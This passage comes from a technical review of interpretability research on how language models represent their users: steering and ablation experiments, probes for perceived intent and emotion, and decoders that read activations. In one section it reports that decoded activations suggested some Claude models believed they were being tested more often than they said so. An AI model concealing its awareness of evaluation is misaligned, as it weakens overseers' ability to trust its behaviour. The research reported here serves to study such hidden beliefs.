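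Steering that reproduces the effect of a stated age may not reproduce what the model does when it has only hints about age. In one of Weeber and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between the models' average results for personas aged 18 to 34 and for those over 55 was 0.013 when the user stated an age, and −0.006 when the cue was real people's earlier conversations. Both differences are small but statistically significant, and they have opposite signs.

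### Cues in matched conversations

Yan and colleagues used only hints about the user. They had GPT-4o write sets of five-turn conversations on the same topics. Each user message contained either one cue to race, gender or age, or a neutral phrase in its place. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers used 50 matched pairs for each of nine groups, such as Black, female or adolescent users, and tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, two Qwen3 models and Phi-4.

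The researchers measured how much the recommendations changed by comparing the plot summaries of the two lists of films and by calculating the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the group. The cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven groups, depending on the model, with four for the smaller Qwen3 model and seven for three of the others. Cues for Black users and for children affected all five models, and cues for white users affected none.

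For the internal signal, the researchers took the difference between the two activations at the last token and divided its length by the length of the activation for the request alone:

*s* = ‖*h*(cue) − *h*(neutral)‖ / ‖*h*(request)‖

They averaged this over layers where patching had shown an influence on the output. The highest correlation between *s* and the change in recommendations was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama. For Black cues, the correlation ranged across the models from 0.49 to 0.82 with plot summaries and from 0.72 to 0.85 with the count of associated films. For white cues, no correlation exceeded 0.34.

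*s* is a length, so it measures how much the cues changed the activation but not how, and it can't distinguish an inference about the user from a change of topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this. They attribute the signal to the cues, not specifically to their demographic content, and don't claim that the model infers an identity first. The weak correlations for white cues add little evidence, because there can't be much of a correlation with recommendations that hardly change.

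The next experiment put cues to two traits in the same conversation, such as race and gender. If the model simply added their effects, the change in the activation would be the sum of the changes that each trait's cues produce alone. The researchers fitted

*v*(both) ≈ *a* *v*(race) + *b* *v*(gender)

separately for each conversation. In Llama, *a* averaged 0.84 and *b* averaged 0.80, where exact addition would give 1 and 1. Across all models and pairs of traits, the fitted sum left about 35% of the vector's length unexplained, compared with 56% for the better of the two single vectors. With the single-cue vectors from a different conversation, it left about 90% unexplained. So the model keeps both kinds of cue, but in a form that depends heavily on the particular conversation.

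Combining traits shifted the film plot summaries 28% to 38% less than the sum of the shifts from each trait alone. For example, if race cues alone shifted the summaries by 0.30 and gender cues alone by 0.20, both together would shift them by 0.31 to 0.36 instead of 0.50.

The format of the answer might be enough to explain the difference, without a later step in the model compressing the two influences. A list has only five places, so if each kind of cue alone replaces three films, the two together can't replace six. The researchers leave open where the difference arises, partly because the internal and external measures use different scales.

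### Removing one trait

Yan and colleagues then tried to remove one trait's influence and leave the other's alone. They averaged the changes in activation for each trait, removed the part that the two averages shared, and ablated what remained with an adjustable strength:

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*v* · *h*)*v*

At *α* = 1, this is ordinary ablation. The largest effects came at *α* = 5, where the component along *v* becomes −4 times its original size. This pushes the activation strongly in the opposite direction instead of removing the trait, so the results at this strength are closer to steering.

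In the smaller Qwen3 model, ablating the race direction at *α* = 5 lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.128 when the other cues concerned age, while ablating a random direction changed it by 0.001. Measured by plot summaries, ablation was also up to 9.2 times as effective as telling the model to ignore demographics. The count of associated films is the stricter test, because an ablation that merely scrambled the recommendations would also do well on the plot-summary measure, which counts any movement away from the films the cue would produce as success.

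The content associated with the ablated trait fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings. In 3 of those 7, the content associated with the other trait stayed about the same. The clearest case was Mistral with race and gender cues, where ablating gender lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 and changed the share of race-associated films by only 0.004. The reductions in the other two cases were much smaller, at 0.030 and 0.039, or less than a fifth of a film per list. The researchers had picked the ablation strength that gave the largest reduction in each setting.

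In other settings, ablating one trait also affected films associated with another. When the researchers ablated race in the smaller Qwen3 model, race-associated films fell by 0.130 and age-associated films fell by 0.104. Ablating age in Mistral lowered age-associated films slightly but raised gender-associated ones by about the same amount.

The models may have separate representations of the traits despite these failures. Each experiment removed only one averaged direction, and the earlier fits suggest that a cue's effect on the activation differs a lot from one conversation to the next. Even where the ablation succeeded, the models may still have represented the trait somewhere else, since the researchers didn't train a new probe afterward.

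### Changing what the model answers about the user

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* measures success by the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. To change "male" to "female", for example, Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average user vector for "male" from the average for "female", multiplied the difference by a matrix trained for this purpose, and added the result to the activation. They tested 86 such changes on 50 conversations each. The table shows the share of answers that flipped with this method, with the ordinary difference of means, and with a random vector.

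| Model | Learned vector | Difference of mean activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Probes on the full activation had scored slightly higher than probes on the learned vector, but intervening on the full activation was again less effective at changing the model's behavior.

The direction of the vectors isn't the only possible explanation for the gap between the methods. Holmov and colleagues attribute the gap purely to direction because all the vectors have the same length before scaling, but they also chose the best strength for each method. More importantly, they measured success with the same kind of multiple-choice question that they had used to train the matrix, while the difference of means had no such training. Replacing the trained matrix with a random one made steering less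 effective for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama. This confirms that the training worked, but not that the model uses these directions when it answers other questions. They also give examples of steered stories and film recommendations in which the protagonist or the film changes, but they don't report a success rate for these.

Results also varied by trait. In all three models, answers about the user's trust in AI and tolerance for its errors flipped 86% to 100% of the time. For continent, the rate was 75% in Llama but only 18% in Qwen3 and 32% in OLMo. The number of options may explain part of this difference. Trust has two values, so any change to the original answer produces the desired one, whereas continent has six.

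In Llama, the learned vectors also flipped 37% of the answers about the 12 untargeted traits. Some of these changes could be reasonable inferences, since a model that now represents a user as poor may also change its answer about the user's education. Others may be answers that were close to a tie. But the difference of means flipped less than 37% of even the answers it targeted, so the learned vectors have a strong effect but aren't very precise.

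Holmov and colleagues also tested whether one model's user vectors work in another model. They found the rotation that best aligned the first model's average vector for each answer with the other model's, then applied it to vectors from individual conversations on which the two models disagreed. The rotated vectors led to the first model's answer in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

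The answer came from a probe on the rotated vector, which the target model never processed, although the paper describes the result as the target model adopting the source model's belief. The rotation was designed to bring the averages for each answer together, so the target model's probes should agree with the source model more often than they would with a random rotation. The result is good evidence that the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly, but both models had read the same conversations, so the shared wording may account for some of the similarity. To show that a belief transfers, the researchers would have to add the rotated vector to the target model's activations and find that its answers change.

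### Controls for a causal claim

The most common control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens. It measures how much an arbitrary disturbance changes the model's answers, which varies a lot between models. In Qwen3, random vectors flipped 27% of the answers, so a success rate of 38% is weaker evidence there than it would be in Llama.

Comparing a method with one random vector isn't enough, because some random vectors happen to have a large effect. In a stricter test, Holmov and colleagues compared each method with the best of three random vectors in 20 cases. A method no better than chance would win about 5. The learned vectors won 15 to 18, depending on the model. The difference of means won 8 in OLMo, which isn't significantly better than chance.

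Even comparing against several random vectors is a fairly weak test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so it may have little effect even when any meaningful vector would have a large one. A vector for an unrelated trait provides a stricter test. For example, when Holmov and colleagues steered the model's representation of the user's intent, they ran the same test with a vector for gender.

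*UPSHIFT* (2026) computes a separate direction for each user's preferences from past chats, and it uses two more controls. It compares a user's direction with another user's, and each direction with its reverse. The reverse is especially useful because it has the same length and lies along the same line. If pushing towards "expert" and pushing towards "novice" both make the answers simpler, the simplicity probably comes from disturbing the model.

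A successful intervention can also have side effects that go unnoticed unless the researcher tests for them. Yan and colleagues tested theirs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores stayed within 0.6 points of normal with ordinary ablation and fell by up to 2.8 points at *α* = 5. These results rule out serious damage to the models' general knowledge, but the researcher has to measure other traits directly to find out whether the intervention also changed, for example, the models' estimate of the user's age.

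Side effects tend to grow with steering strength. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered language models that were playing users with assigned profiles. GPT 5 Mini compared four versions of each conversation, one unsteered and three steered at increasing strengths, and ranked them from 1 (clearest) to 4 by how clearly the simulated user showed an assigned attribute. For depth of inquiry, the average rank worsened from 2.19 without steering to 2.84 at the highest strength. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which concerns the model's own persona, suggests a possible reason, which is that vectors from the residual stream pick up unrelated information because the stream combines the output of all earlier layers.

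Strong steering can also change the model's own writing style rather than how it treats the user. When Van Koevering and Field used a direction derived from users' requests to steer Llama towards phrasing more common among women, the model's own writing became full of hedges such as "I'm not sure if". At double the strength, the output broke down into repetitions of "you". Steering in the opposite direction produced faulty output even at the lower strength.

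The added vector needs to be comparable in size to the differences between activations in real conversations. Holmov and colleagues allowed vectors up to 1.91 times as long as the average activation in Llama. Adding a perpendicular vector of that length turns an average-length activation by about 62 degrees, so the added vector makes up most of the result. They excluded strengths at which more than 15% of the questions no longer got a usable answer, but a model can give a clear answer from an activation that no conversation would produce.

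The distance between the group averages is a natural unit for the strength of the push. In the worked example, the novice and expert averages are 2.236 apart along *v*, so a push of that size gives a typical novice the score of a typical expert. If the answers start to change at around that strength and change further as it increases, the direction may explain how the model treats real novices and experts. If they change only at ten times that strength, the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary conversations.

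## Probing for perceived intent and emotion

Intent is harder to label than age because it can change during a conversation. A user might ask about locks out of curiosity and decide ten minutes later to pick a neighbour's lock, so one label for the whole conversation would be wrong for part of it. Researchers can ask for a user's age in a survey, but people who plan to misuse a chatbot are unlikely to admit it.

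Labels for intent usually come from someone who reads the text and infers the goal. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains safety classifiers to describe what users want, compares the generated descriptions with ones people wrote. A judge model rejects a description if it presents a harmful request as benign, or a benign one as harmful. Labels like these record how a careful reader would interpret the prompt, so they miss any purpose the user did not reveal.

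That reader relies heavily on the request, which causes another problem because intent is hard to separate from the request itself. A researcher can vary the user's age and keep the question fixed, since a teenager and a pensioner can both ask how to boil an egg. But a user who asks how to empty someone else's bank account reveals her intent through the question. A probe could score well on intent just by recognising dangerous requests, without detecting anything else about the user.

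### A definition based on answers

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, define the understanding of intent by a model's answers alone. Let τ(*p*) be the intent behind a prompt *p*, and let π(*p*) be the probabilities of the model's possible answers to it. The model understands intent if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts *p* and *q*:

- **Consistency:** if τ(*p*) = τ(*q*), then π(*p*) = π(*q*).
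- **Sensitivity:** if τ(*p*) ≠ τ(*q*), then π(*p*) ≠ π(*q*).

A model should give the same answers to two phrasings of a question about the capital of France, and different answers to a question about the capital of Spain. A model that answers "three" to one phrasing of a question and "3" to another would fail the first condition if it were taken literally, so a looser version lets an evaluator decide which answers are equivalent.

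To measure this, Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write 24 estimation tasks on subjects such as travel and personal finance. Each task had 12 versions that differed in a detail, such as the user's income in a question about tax, and each version counted as a separate intent. The researchers varied the phrasing by translating the questions through a chain of languages and back into English. They then scaled the numerical answers *v* to a total variance of 1 and split it into three shares:

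intent share = Var[E(*v* | intent)]

phrasing share = E[Var(E(*v* | phrasing) | intent)]

remainder = E[Var(*v* | phrasing)]

The remainder is variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in two small Llama models and about 50% in three larger Llama and Gemma models.

The larger models' answers also depended more on phrasing, so the ratio of the intent share to the sum of the intent and phrasing shares was higher for the small models. This doesn't mean that the small models understood intent better, because the ratio leaves out random variation. Suppose a small model has shares of 0.20 for intent, 0.05 for phrasing and 0.75 for random variation, and a large one has shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The ratio is 0.80 for the small model and 0.67 for the large one. Kunievsky and Evans therefore take the harmonic mean of this ratio and the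 intent share, which gives 0.32 for the small model and 0.57 for the large one.

The definition covers what answer the user wants, but not why she wants it. Because τ assigns one intent to each prompt, a locksmith and a burglar who type the same words count as having the same intent. Their intents can differ only if something earlier in the text reveals their purposes. A model could also meet both conditions without representing a user at all.

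### A direction that predicts refusal

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* treats intent as whether the user is acting in good faith. Holmov and colleagues used the model's own answers, chosen from options such as "good-faith" and "abusive", to find a direction that runs from adversarial to benign users.

They then measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's user vector lay along this direction for each of 390 prompts from a collection of forbidden questions. A classifier given only this measurement predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 88% in cross-validation. The accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many of the prompts the model refused.

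An AUC of 0.94 is impressive for a single score, but it's weak evidence that the score measures a belief about the user. A question on its own reveals little about its author except what she wants to know, so the prompts' scores probably differ mainly because some questions seem more dangerous than others. The wording floor for these prompts would help show how much the activations add.

The score could also reflect the coming refusal, since it is taken from the last token before the reply. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, emotion readings just before the reply mostly matched its tone.

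Holmov and colleagues also report that changing the inferred intent altered how often the model refused, but did not fully determine whether it refused. This is better evidence that the direction matters for refusal, but it doesn't show what the direction represents, since a direction for "this request is dangerous" could have the same effect.

### Four traits on one axis

The direction for intent was nearly the same as three others, which run from skepticism of AI to trust in it, from low to high tolerance for its errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. The mean cosine similarity among the four was 0.91, which corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees.

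Holmov and colleagues conclude that the models represent these four traits along a single direction, and they use intent to stand for all four. If they are right, the result about refusal could almost as easily be described as "trust in AI predicts refusal", because the name "intent" comes from the question the researchers asked, and the other three questions would have led to nearly the same direction.

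The shared axis could also come from the training data. The researchers added the WildJailbreak prompts to the real chats from WildChat because some safety-related traits are rare in ordinary chats. The benign and adversarial examples therefore came largely from different collections, which may also differ in length, style and subject.

A short calculation shows how this could produce a shared axis. Let *m*(J) be the average user vector for the jailbreak prompts and *m*(W) the average for the real chats. Suppose a trait makes no difference to the vectors within either collection. If jailbreak prompts make up a share *p* of the users with one value of the trait and a share *q* of those with the other, the difference between the two averages is

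*v* = (*p* − *q*)(*m*(J) − *m*(W))

Suppose a model represents neither the user's intent nor the user's trust, and the prompts used to probe for both come from two collections, one of them jailbreak prompts. If jailbreak prompts make up 90% of the "adversarial" group and 10% of the "benign" group, the direction for intent is 0.8 times the difference between the collections' mean activations. If they make up 70% of the "skeptical" group and 40% of the "trusting" group, the direction for trust is 0.3 times the same difference. The two directions therefore have a cosine similarity of 1.

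This is an extreme case, and real traits probably make some difference within each collection. The researchers could find out how much by computing the four directions from the WildChat conversations alone. If the cosine stayed near 0.9, the difference between the collections couldn't be the explanation.

Even then, the labels might overlap. A model that labels a user hostile may also label him skeptical and intolerant of errors, because it has formed one general impression of him. Prompts from skeptical but harmless users would help test for this. In one of the researchers' test prompts, the user says "I don't really trust AI answers" and then asks for ways to conserve energy. If the intent probe classifies this user as adversarial, it is measuring something broader than intent.

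### Harmful requests labelled as intent

Other research uses "intent" to mean a property of the request. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed directions from 100 harmful instructions and 100 ordinary ones, from two different collections. The best method separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUC of 0.982 across 12 small models. It also worked on three collections of harmful prompts not used in training, and on harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

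A prompt's source can reveal its label. In this study, the harmful instructions all ended with a full stop and the ordinary ones typically didn't, so a classifier using only the final punctuation could separate them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training. Differences in length or style between collections are harder to remove.

The direction also depended on how he read the activations. He either took the maximum of each activation dimension over all the prompt's tokens or used only the last token before the reply. At the same layer, the two resulting directions were 73 degrees apart, yet each still separated the prompts well when applied to the other kind of activation. He concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the procedure, not a unique feature of the model.

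Directions with the same name can therefore differ more than directions with different names. An angle of 73 degrees has a cosine of about 0.29, far below the 0.91 among Holmov and colleagues' four traits. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and kinds of vector, but they show why a direction's name doesn't reliably indicate what it represents.

The harmfulness reading was almost equally accurate in versions of the models that no longer refused. Recognising a dangerous request and refusing it are therefore at least partly separate. A probe that predicts refusal could be detecting either one, and neither is the same as judging the user's motives.

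*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) also infers harmful intent from prompts labelled harmful or benign. The average reading for harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for benign prompts stayed close to zero. The paper describes this as harmful intent emerging with depth, but the rise may only reflect how the model processes the content of the request.

Even an accurate detector of dangerous requests can wrongly flag many users. When Llorente-Saguer set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts were flagged, his best method caught about 80% of the harmful ones. If 10 out of 10,000 prompts were harmful, it would catch about 8 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. If a dashboard labeled prompts "adversarial" at this threshold, more than 90% of those labels would be wrong.

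### Several dimensions for a persona

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (ICML 2026 workshop) describes users by their knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each divided into subcategories. It finds that user personas occupy coherent low-dimensional subspaces rather than a single generic direction. Positions along directions within these subspaces predicted whether the model would refuse individual prompts, and intervening along these directions changed the model's inferred profile of the user.

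This result and the single axis that Holmov and colleagues found can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The four traits in that study all concern how cooperative the user seems, so a model could still represent a user's knowledge or sadness along other directions.

A subspace can be low-dimensional simply because the researcher used few subcategories. If a researcher averages the activations for each of five subcategories and subtracts the overall mean, the results always fit in four dimensions or fewer, regardless of the model. The finding is more informative if the subspace needs fewer dimensions than that, or if it also contains the activations of users from a subcategory that the researcher left out.

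### Emotion and refused requests

Perceived emotion is easier to separate from the request, since a user can ask for the same thing while calm or upset. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 512 harmful and harmless requests and made a second version of each by adding a first-person emotional statement at the start, using 48 templates that covered six kinds of emotional expression. People and GPT-4o reviewed a sample to confirm that the added statement hadn't changed the request's aim or risk.

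With the emotional opening, Llama-3.1-8B refused 21.35% of the harmless requests, up from 17.19%. Qwen3-8B also refused more harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests did not change as consistently.

The effect was visible before the reply began. Miao and colleagues compared the model's preference for first words that signal refusal with its preference for first words that signal compliance:

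*M* = log Σ exp(*g*(refusal word)) − log Σ exp(*g*(compliance word))

Here *g* is the score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. The emotional opening raised *M* by 0.73 on average in Llama, which roughly doubles the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word (*e*^0.73 ≈ 2.1). The activations also moved along a direction that separates refused requests from answered ones.

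This is good evidence that emotional language affects refusals, but the probe measures refusal, not the user's mood. The model may have learned to be cautious after words common in conversations about a crisis, without ever representing the user as upset. To test this, a researcher could attribute the emotion to someone else. If "my sister is terrified" has the same effect as "I'm terrified", the model is probably reacting to the emotional language and not to the user's state.

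Some of the refusals may also be attempts to comfort the user. In the researchers' illustration, the model reassures an upset user and does not do the task. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that the "loving" reading in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises just before the reply to an emotional message.

It's unclear whether larger models behave the same way. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic describes very low refusal rates for harmless prompts in areas that include user wellbeing. The rates could be low overall and still differ between calm and upset users.

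Emotion probes have the same problem with dangerous requests as intent probes. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to increase engagement among young, low-income players who spend heavily on the games of chance in the user's mobile game. The "anger" reading rises while the model reasons about the harm to those players. The user's message is businesslike, so a dashboard that used this vector to measure the user's mood would show anger when the model had only recognised an objectionable request.

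Emotion labels can also be lopsided, which makes accuracy a poor measure. In Holmov and colleagues' data, OLMo-3-7B judged the user emotionally neutral in 82% of conversations.

### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a method that turns a model's activations into ordinary text. During safety tests, the texts suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview more often believed they were being tested than said so. This belief concerns the purpose of the conversation, so it is close to a belief about the user's intent.

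*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, describes another case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or Chinese. In one example, a user writes a depressed message at 3 a.m., with a glass of vodka at hand and their mother asleep in the next room. The text decoded from every token before the reply describes the hypothesis that the user's first language is Russian, and this hypothesis appears before the word "vodka".

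The behaviour came from faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language. The model may have inferred a Russian-speaking user, as the decoded text suggests, or it may have learned that a certain style of English comes before a Russian reply. The same ambiguity applies to the football example and its spelling of "color".

These are case studies, so they don't show how often such readings are right or give false alarms. The systematic measurements of perceived intent come from much smaller open models. Holmov and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Llorente-Saguer's largest had 9 billion. Anthropic also studied emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the vectors in that study aren't specific to the user.

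### Keeping the request the same

To separate intent from content, a researcher needs identical requests from users with different purposes, where only the earlier context reveals the difference. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar for emotion. A user says that things in a ten-year marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in exactly the same words. During the shared words, the "happy" reading hardly differs between the two versions in the early layers, but it does differ in the late layers, and the difference is especially large just before the reply. Since the words describing the party are identical, the difference must come from the earlier context.

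For intent, two users could ask the same question, "How can I find out where he lives now?" One has found the man's wallet and wants to return it, while the other wants to frighten him. The word "frighten" could affect the later activations by itself, so both purposes should appear in every conversation. The user can say that she and a friend are looking for the same man, one to return his wallet and the other to frighten him, and then say which one she is. The order of the purposes should also vary, as with the worried and calm notes about an operation.

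The researcher should vary the user's tone separately and end some conversations with an unrelated request. The table shows what different probes would then detect.

| User's purpose | Tone | Final request | Probe for intent | Probe for tone | Probe for a dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the wallet | Polite | His address | Benign | Friendly | Low |
| Return the wallet | Rude | His address | Benign | Hostile | Low |
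| Frighten him | Polite | His address | Adversarial | Friendly | High |
| Frighten him | Rude | His address | Adversarial | Hostile | High |
| Frighten him | Polite | The capital of Peru | Adversarial | Friendly | Low |

A probe that detects only dangerous wording would give the same reading in the first four rows. A probe for danger in context would match a probe for intent in those rows, because the man's address is more dangerous if someone who wants to frighten him has it. The last row is needed to distinguish these two probes. The user who feels great after 8,000 mg of Tylenol and wants more is a useful opposite case, because the request is dangerous but the user means no harm.

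In the last row, if the reading stays adversarial while the user asks about Peru, it probably concerns the user. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the model may still have a view of her that it retrieves only when it's relevant, as Sofroniew and colleagues suggest for emotions.

The researcher should train the probe on other conversations and apply it at the last token of the final request. She should also ask the model about the user's intent in a separate copy of each conversation. If the model's answers don't distinguish the two purposes, it may not have inferred which one is the user's, and a probe that doesn't distinguish them either may be measuring the model's guess correctly. If the answers do distinguish them but the probe doesn't, the probe is measuring something other than the model's guess about intent.

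## Decoders that answer open questions about the user

A probe for intent gives only a score for intent. If the model has also inferred that the user is a nurse, the researcher will miss it unless she has trained a probe for occupation. A *decoder* is a second language model that receives the activations and answers questions about them in words, so she can ask "What is this user's occupation?" without training anything new.

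Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt set out the approach in *LatentQA*, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended it to decoders meant to answer any question about a model's activations. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce applied the approach to users, training decoders for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1.

### How LatentQA works

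The decoder starts as a copy of the model it will read. Choi and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a conversation and record the activation for each token of the user's message.
2. Give the decoder a row of question marks, one for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"
3. Replace the decoder's activations for the question marks with the recorded ones. The decoder never receives the user's words.
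4. Adjust the decoder to make the correct answer more likely, by minimising −log *p*(answer | question, activations) over many examples.

Step 4 keeps the decoder's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, a technique called LoRA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the matrix.

The researcher can then ask the decoder any question. To get probabilities, she asks a multiple-choice question, starts the decoder's reply with "The answer is", and records the probability it assigns to each option's letter. Choi and colleagues averaged these probabilities over several wordings and orders of the options.

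### Training on revealed beliefs

The decoder needs correct answers to learn from, which Choi and colleagues took from revealed beliefs. Their dataset, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

The researchers then checked whether the model had used the information. They sampled two answers to each prompt and asked GPT-4.1-mini which value of the attribute each answer assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. They asked ten times per answer, with the options in different orders, and averaged the probabilities. An example stayed in the dataset if the stated value was the most likely and its probability was at least 0.01 higher than without the system prompt.

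Suppose the judge gives "monthly" an average of 0.8 for one answer and 0.6 for the other. The revealed belief in "monthly" is then 0.7. If the same question without the system prompt gives 0.3, the example passes. If it gives 0.7, the example fails, because the model would have assumed monthly exercise even without the system prompt.

The filter kept 78,964 of 399,232 examples (20%) for the smaller model and 109,514 of 421,632 (26%) for the larger one. It also removed badly written prompts and questions that didn't depend on the trait, so the share removed doesn't measure how often the models ignored the user's traits. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, checked the remaining examples again and wrote the questions and answers for the decoder.

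The researchers trained on 74 attributes and held out gender, age group, religion, region, employment and marital status. The decoder received activations only from the user's message, so it couldn't copy the trait directly from the system prompt. For example, if the user asks about calories without mentioning exercise, any trace of their exercise habits in those activations must have come from the system prompt through attention.

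Because of the filter, the stated trait and the revealed belief are the same in every training example, so only a test where they differ can show which one the decoder reads.

### Reading real conversations

PRISM, the collection of real chats with survey answers, provides such a test. Getting revealed beliefs from these chats was difficult because the request itself can bias the model. When the researchers asked for a story about the user, for example, the main character was almost always a woman. Asking for a Wikipedia infobox about the user and asking for an obituary both worked for gender in the smaller model, and the researchers kept only conversations where both gave the same gender. They found no suitable requests for other traits or for the larger model.

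The decoder matched the users' own survey answers 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. If both of the decoder's figures cover the same conversations, in at least 12% of them it matched the model's revealed belief but not the user's answer. A decoder that reads the model's belief about the user should make this kind of error.

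The 73% score would be less impressive if the model's guesses varied little, because a decoder that always gave the most common guess could then also score well.

With the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder matched the survey answers for gender 47% of the time. Asking the model directly matched them 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. Results from two models are weak evidence for a trend, and 47% is a poor score, since guessing "male" or "female" at random would do about as well. The decoder may have done better mostly because the larger model tends not to name a gender when asked.

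Linear probes trained on SynthSys did worse than the decoder on conversations in other formats. On PRISM, a decoder trained on synthetic examples about gender predicted the model's revealed belief better than a probe trained on the users' real genders. The researchers rightly stress this result, because many studies train probes on real traits and treat the probes' outputs as the model's beliefs.

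The result is weaker evidence about whether decoders are better than probes, because the two had different labels. The researchers also trained a probe on revealed beliefs, which makes a fairer comparison, but they don't claim that the decoder beat it. The decoder also read every token of the user's message, while the probe read only the last five tokens before the reply because it needs a fixed-size input. Averaging over the user's message would have avoided this limit.

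Specialised training data mattered little for reading. A decoder trained on the general-purpose data from *LatentQA* did about as well as the specialised one on PRISM and slightly worse on SynthSys. It was almost perfect on SelfDescribe, a set of first-person descriptions that hint at the user's gender, country, occupation or religion.

### Changing the model through the decoder

A decoder doesn't supply a direction to steer along, but it allows another kind of intervention. To change a user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon, Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write ten questions and answers that fit a user in Lebanon. They then kept the decoder fixed and adjusted the activations *h* to maximise

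average of log *p*(target answer | question, *h*)

After 20 small adjustments, they put the new activations back into the language model and looked at its answers.

The experiment used two decoders, one that read only layer 15 and one that read every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading traits, and both soon switched to the target answer. The model's answers also changed for most of the pairs tested when the all-layer decoder was used, but changed much less with the single-layer decoder.

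One likely reason is that an edit at layer 15 comes too late, because later tokens have already drawn information from the user's unedited words in the first 15 layers. Editing all layers prevents this, but it also changes many more numbers. Another possibility is that the adjustments change a feature that affects the decoder's answer but that the model doesn't use.

A decoder's accuracy didn't reliably predict how well it could steer the model. The version trained on general-purpose data was better at reading SelfDescribe but worse at steering. A version trained without the filter for revealed beliefs was worse at reading but steered about equally well. A third version, which read the attention mechanism's keys and values, matched the all-layer decoder at reading but couldn't steer the model.

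### Answers through a short list of concepts

A decoder's answer is hard to check because it could depend on any of the thousands of numbers it receives for each token. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the decoder work from a short list instead. An *encoder* scores each token's activation *a* along 32,768 directions, called concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix turns the result back into a vector that the decoder can use:

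*a*′ = *W*₂ TopK(*W*₁*a* + *b*)

The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the same 16 concepts have to serve for questions about gender, employment or anything else.

The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. The language model reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations for the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on SynthSys, using 78 attributes and holding out gender and age.

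The decoder did poorly on gender and age when trained on little web text, but from 36 million tokens onwards it did about as well as a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations. A version that used concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct activations instead of predicting text, did poorly. So a short list of concepts can carry enough information about these two traits if the encoder and decoder learn it together. On harder tasks, the list can leave out too much. For one type of jailbreak, removing the list more than tripled how often the decoder recognised that the model was about to give harmful instructions.

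A researcher can inspect the concepts behind an answer. An automated system describes each concept based on the text that activates it most. When a system prompt described the user as a woman, the relevant concepts included words such as "her", "girl" and "she". When a system prompt mentioned male-pattern genetic predispositions, they included the names Jeff and Luis. A researcher who already has the answer "male" can see how these names support it, but without that answer, they could just mean that the conversation mentions someone called Jeff.

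Huang and colleagues also used the concepts to check a surprising answer. They asked the decoder whether Llama, when it refused harmful requests, was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the answers mentioned legal liability. A concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. However, the description of that concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so it may be active for many harmless requests too. Running the same check on harmless requests would show whether the concept's activity supports the decoder's answers.

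### Who does the inferring

A linear probe can do little more than add up numbers, but a decoder is a language model that can infer as much about people as the model it reads. Suppose a user says he starts every day with kimchi stew. The activations may preserve the word "kimchi" without any inference about the user, and the decoder could recover the word and infer that he is Korean. The researcher would then wrongly attribute the decoder's inference to the model.

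Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this possibility with facts such as a country's currency. A LatentQA decoder answered 64% of the questions correctly from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and the same Llama model scored 64% when given only the text. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Llama's answers from the reconstructed text were at least as accurate as the decoder's for four of the six kinds of fact.

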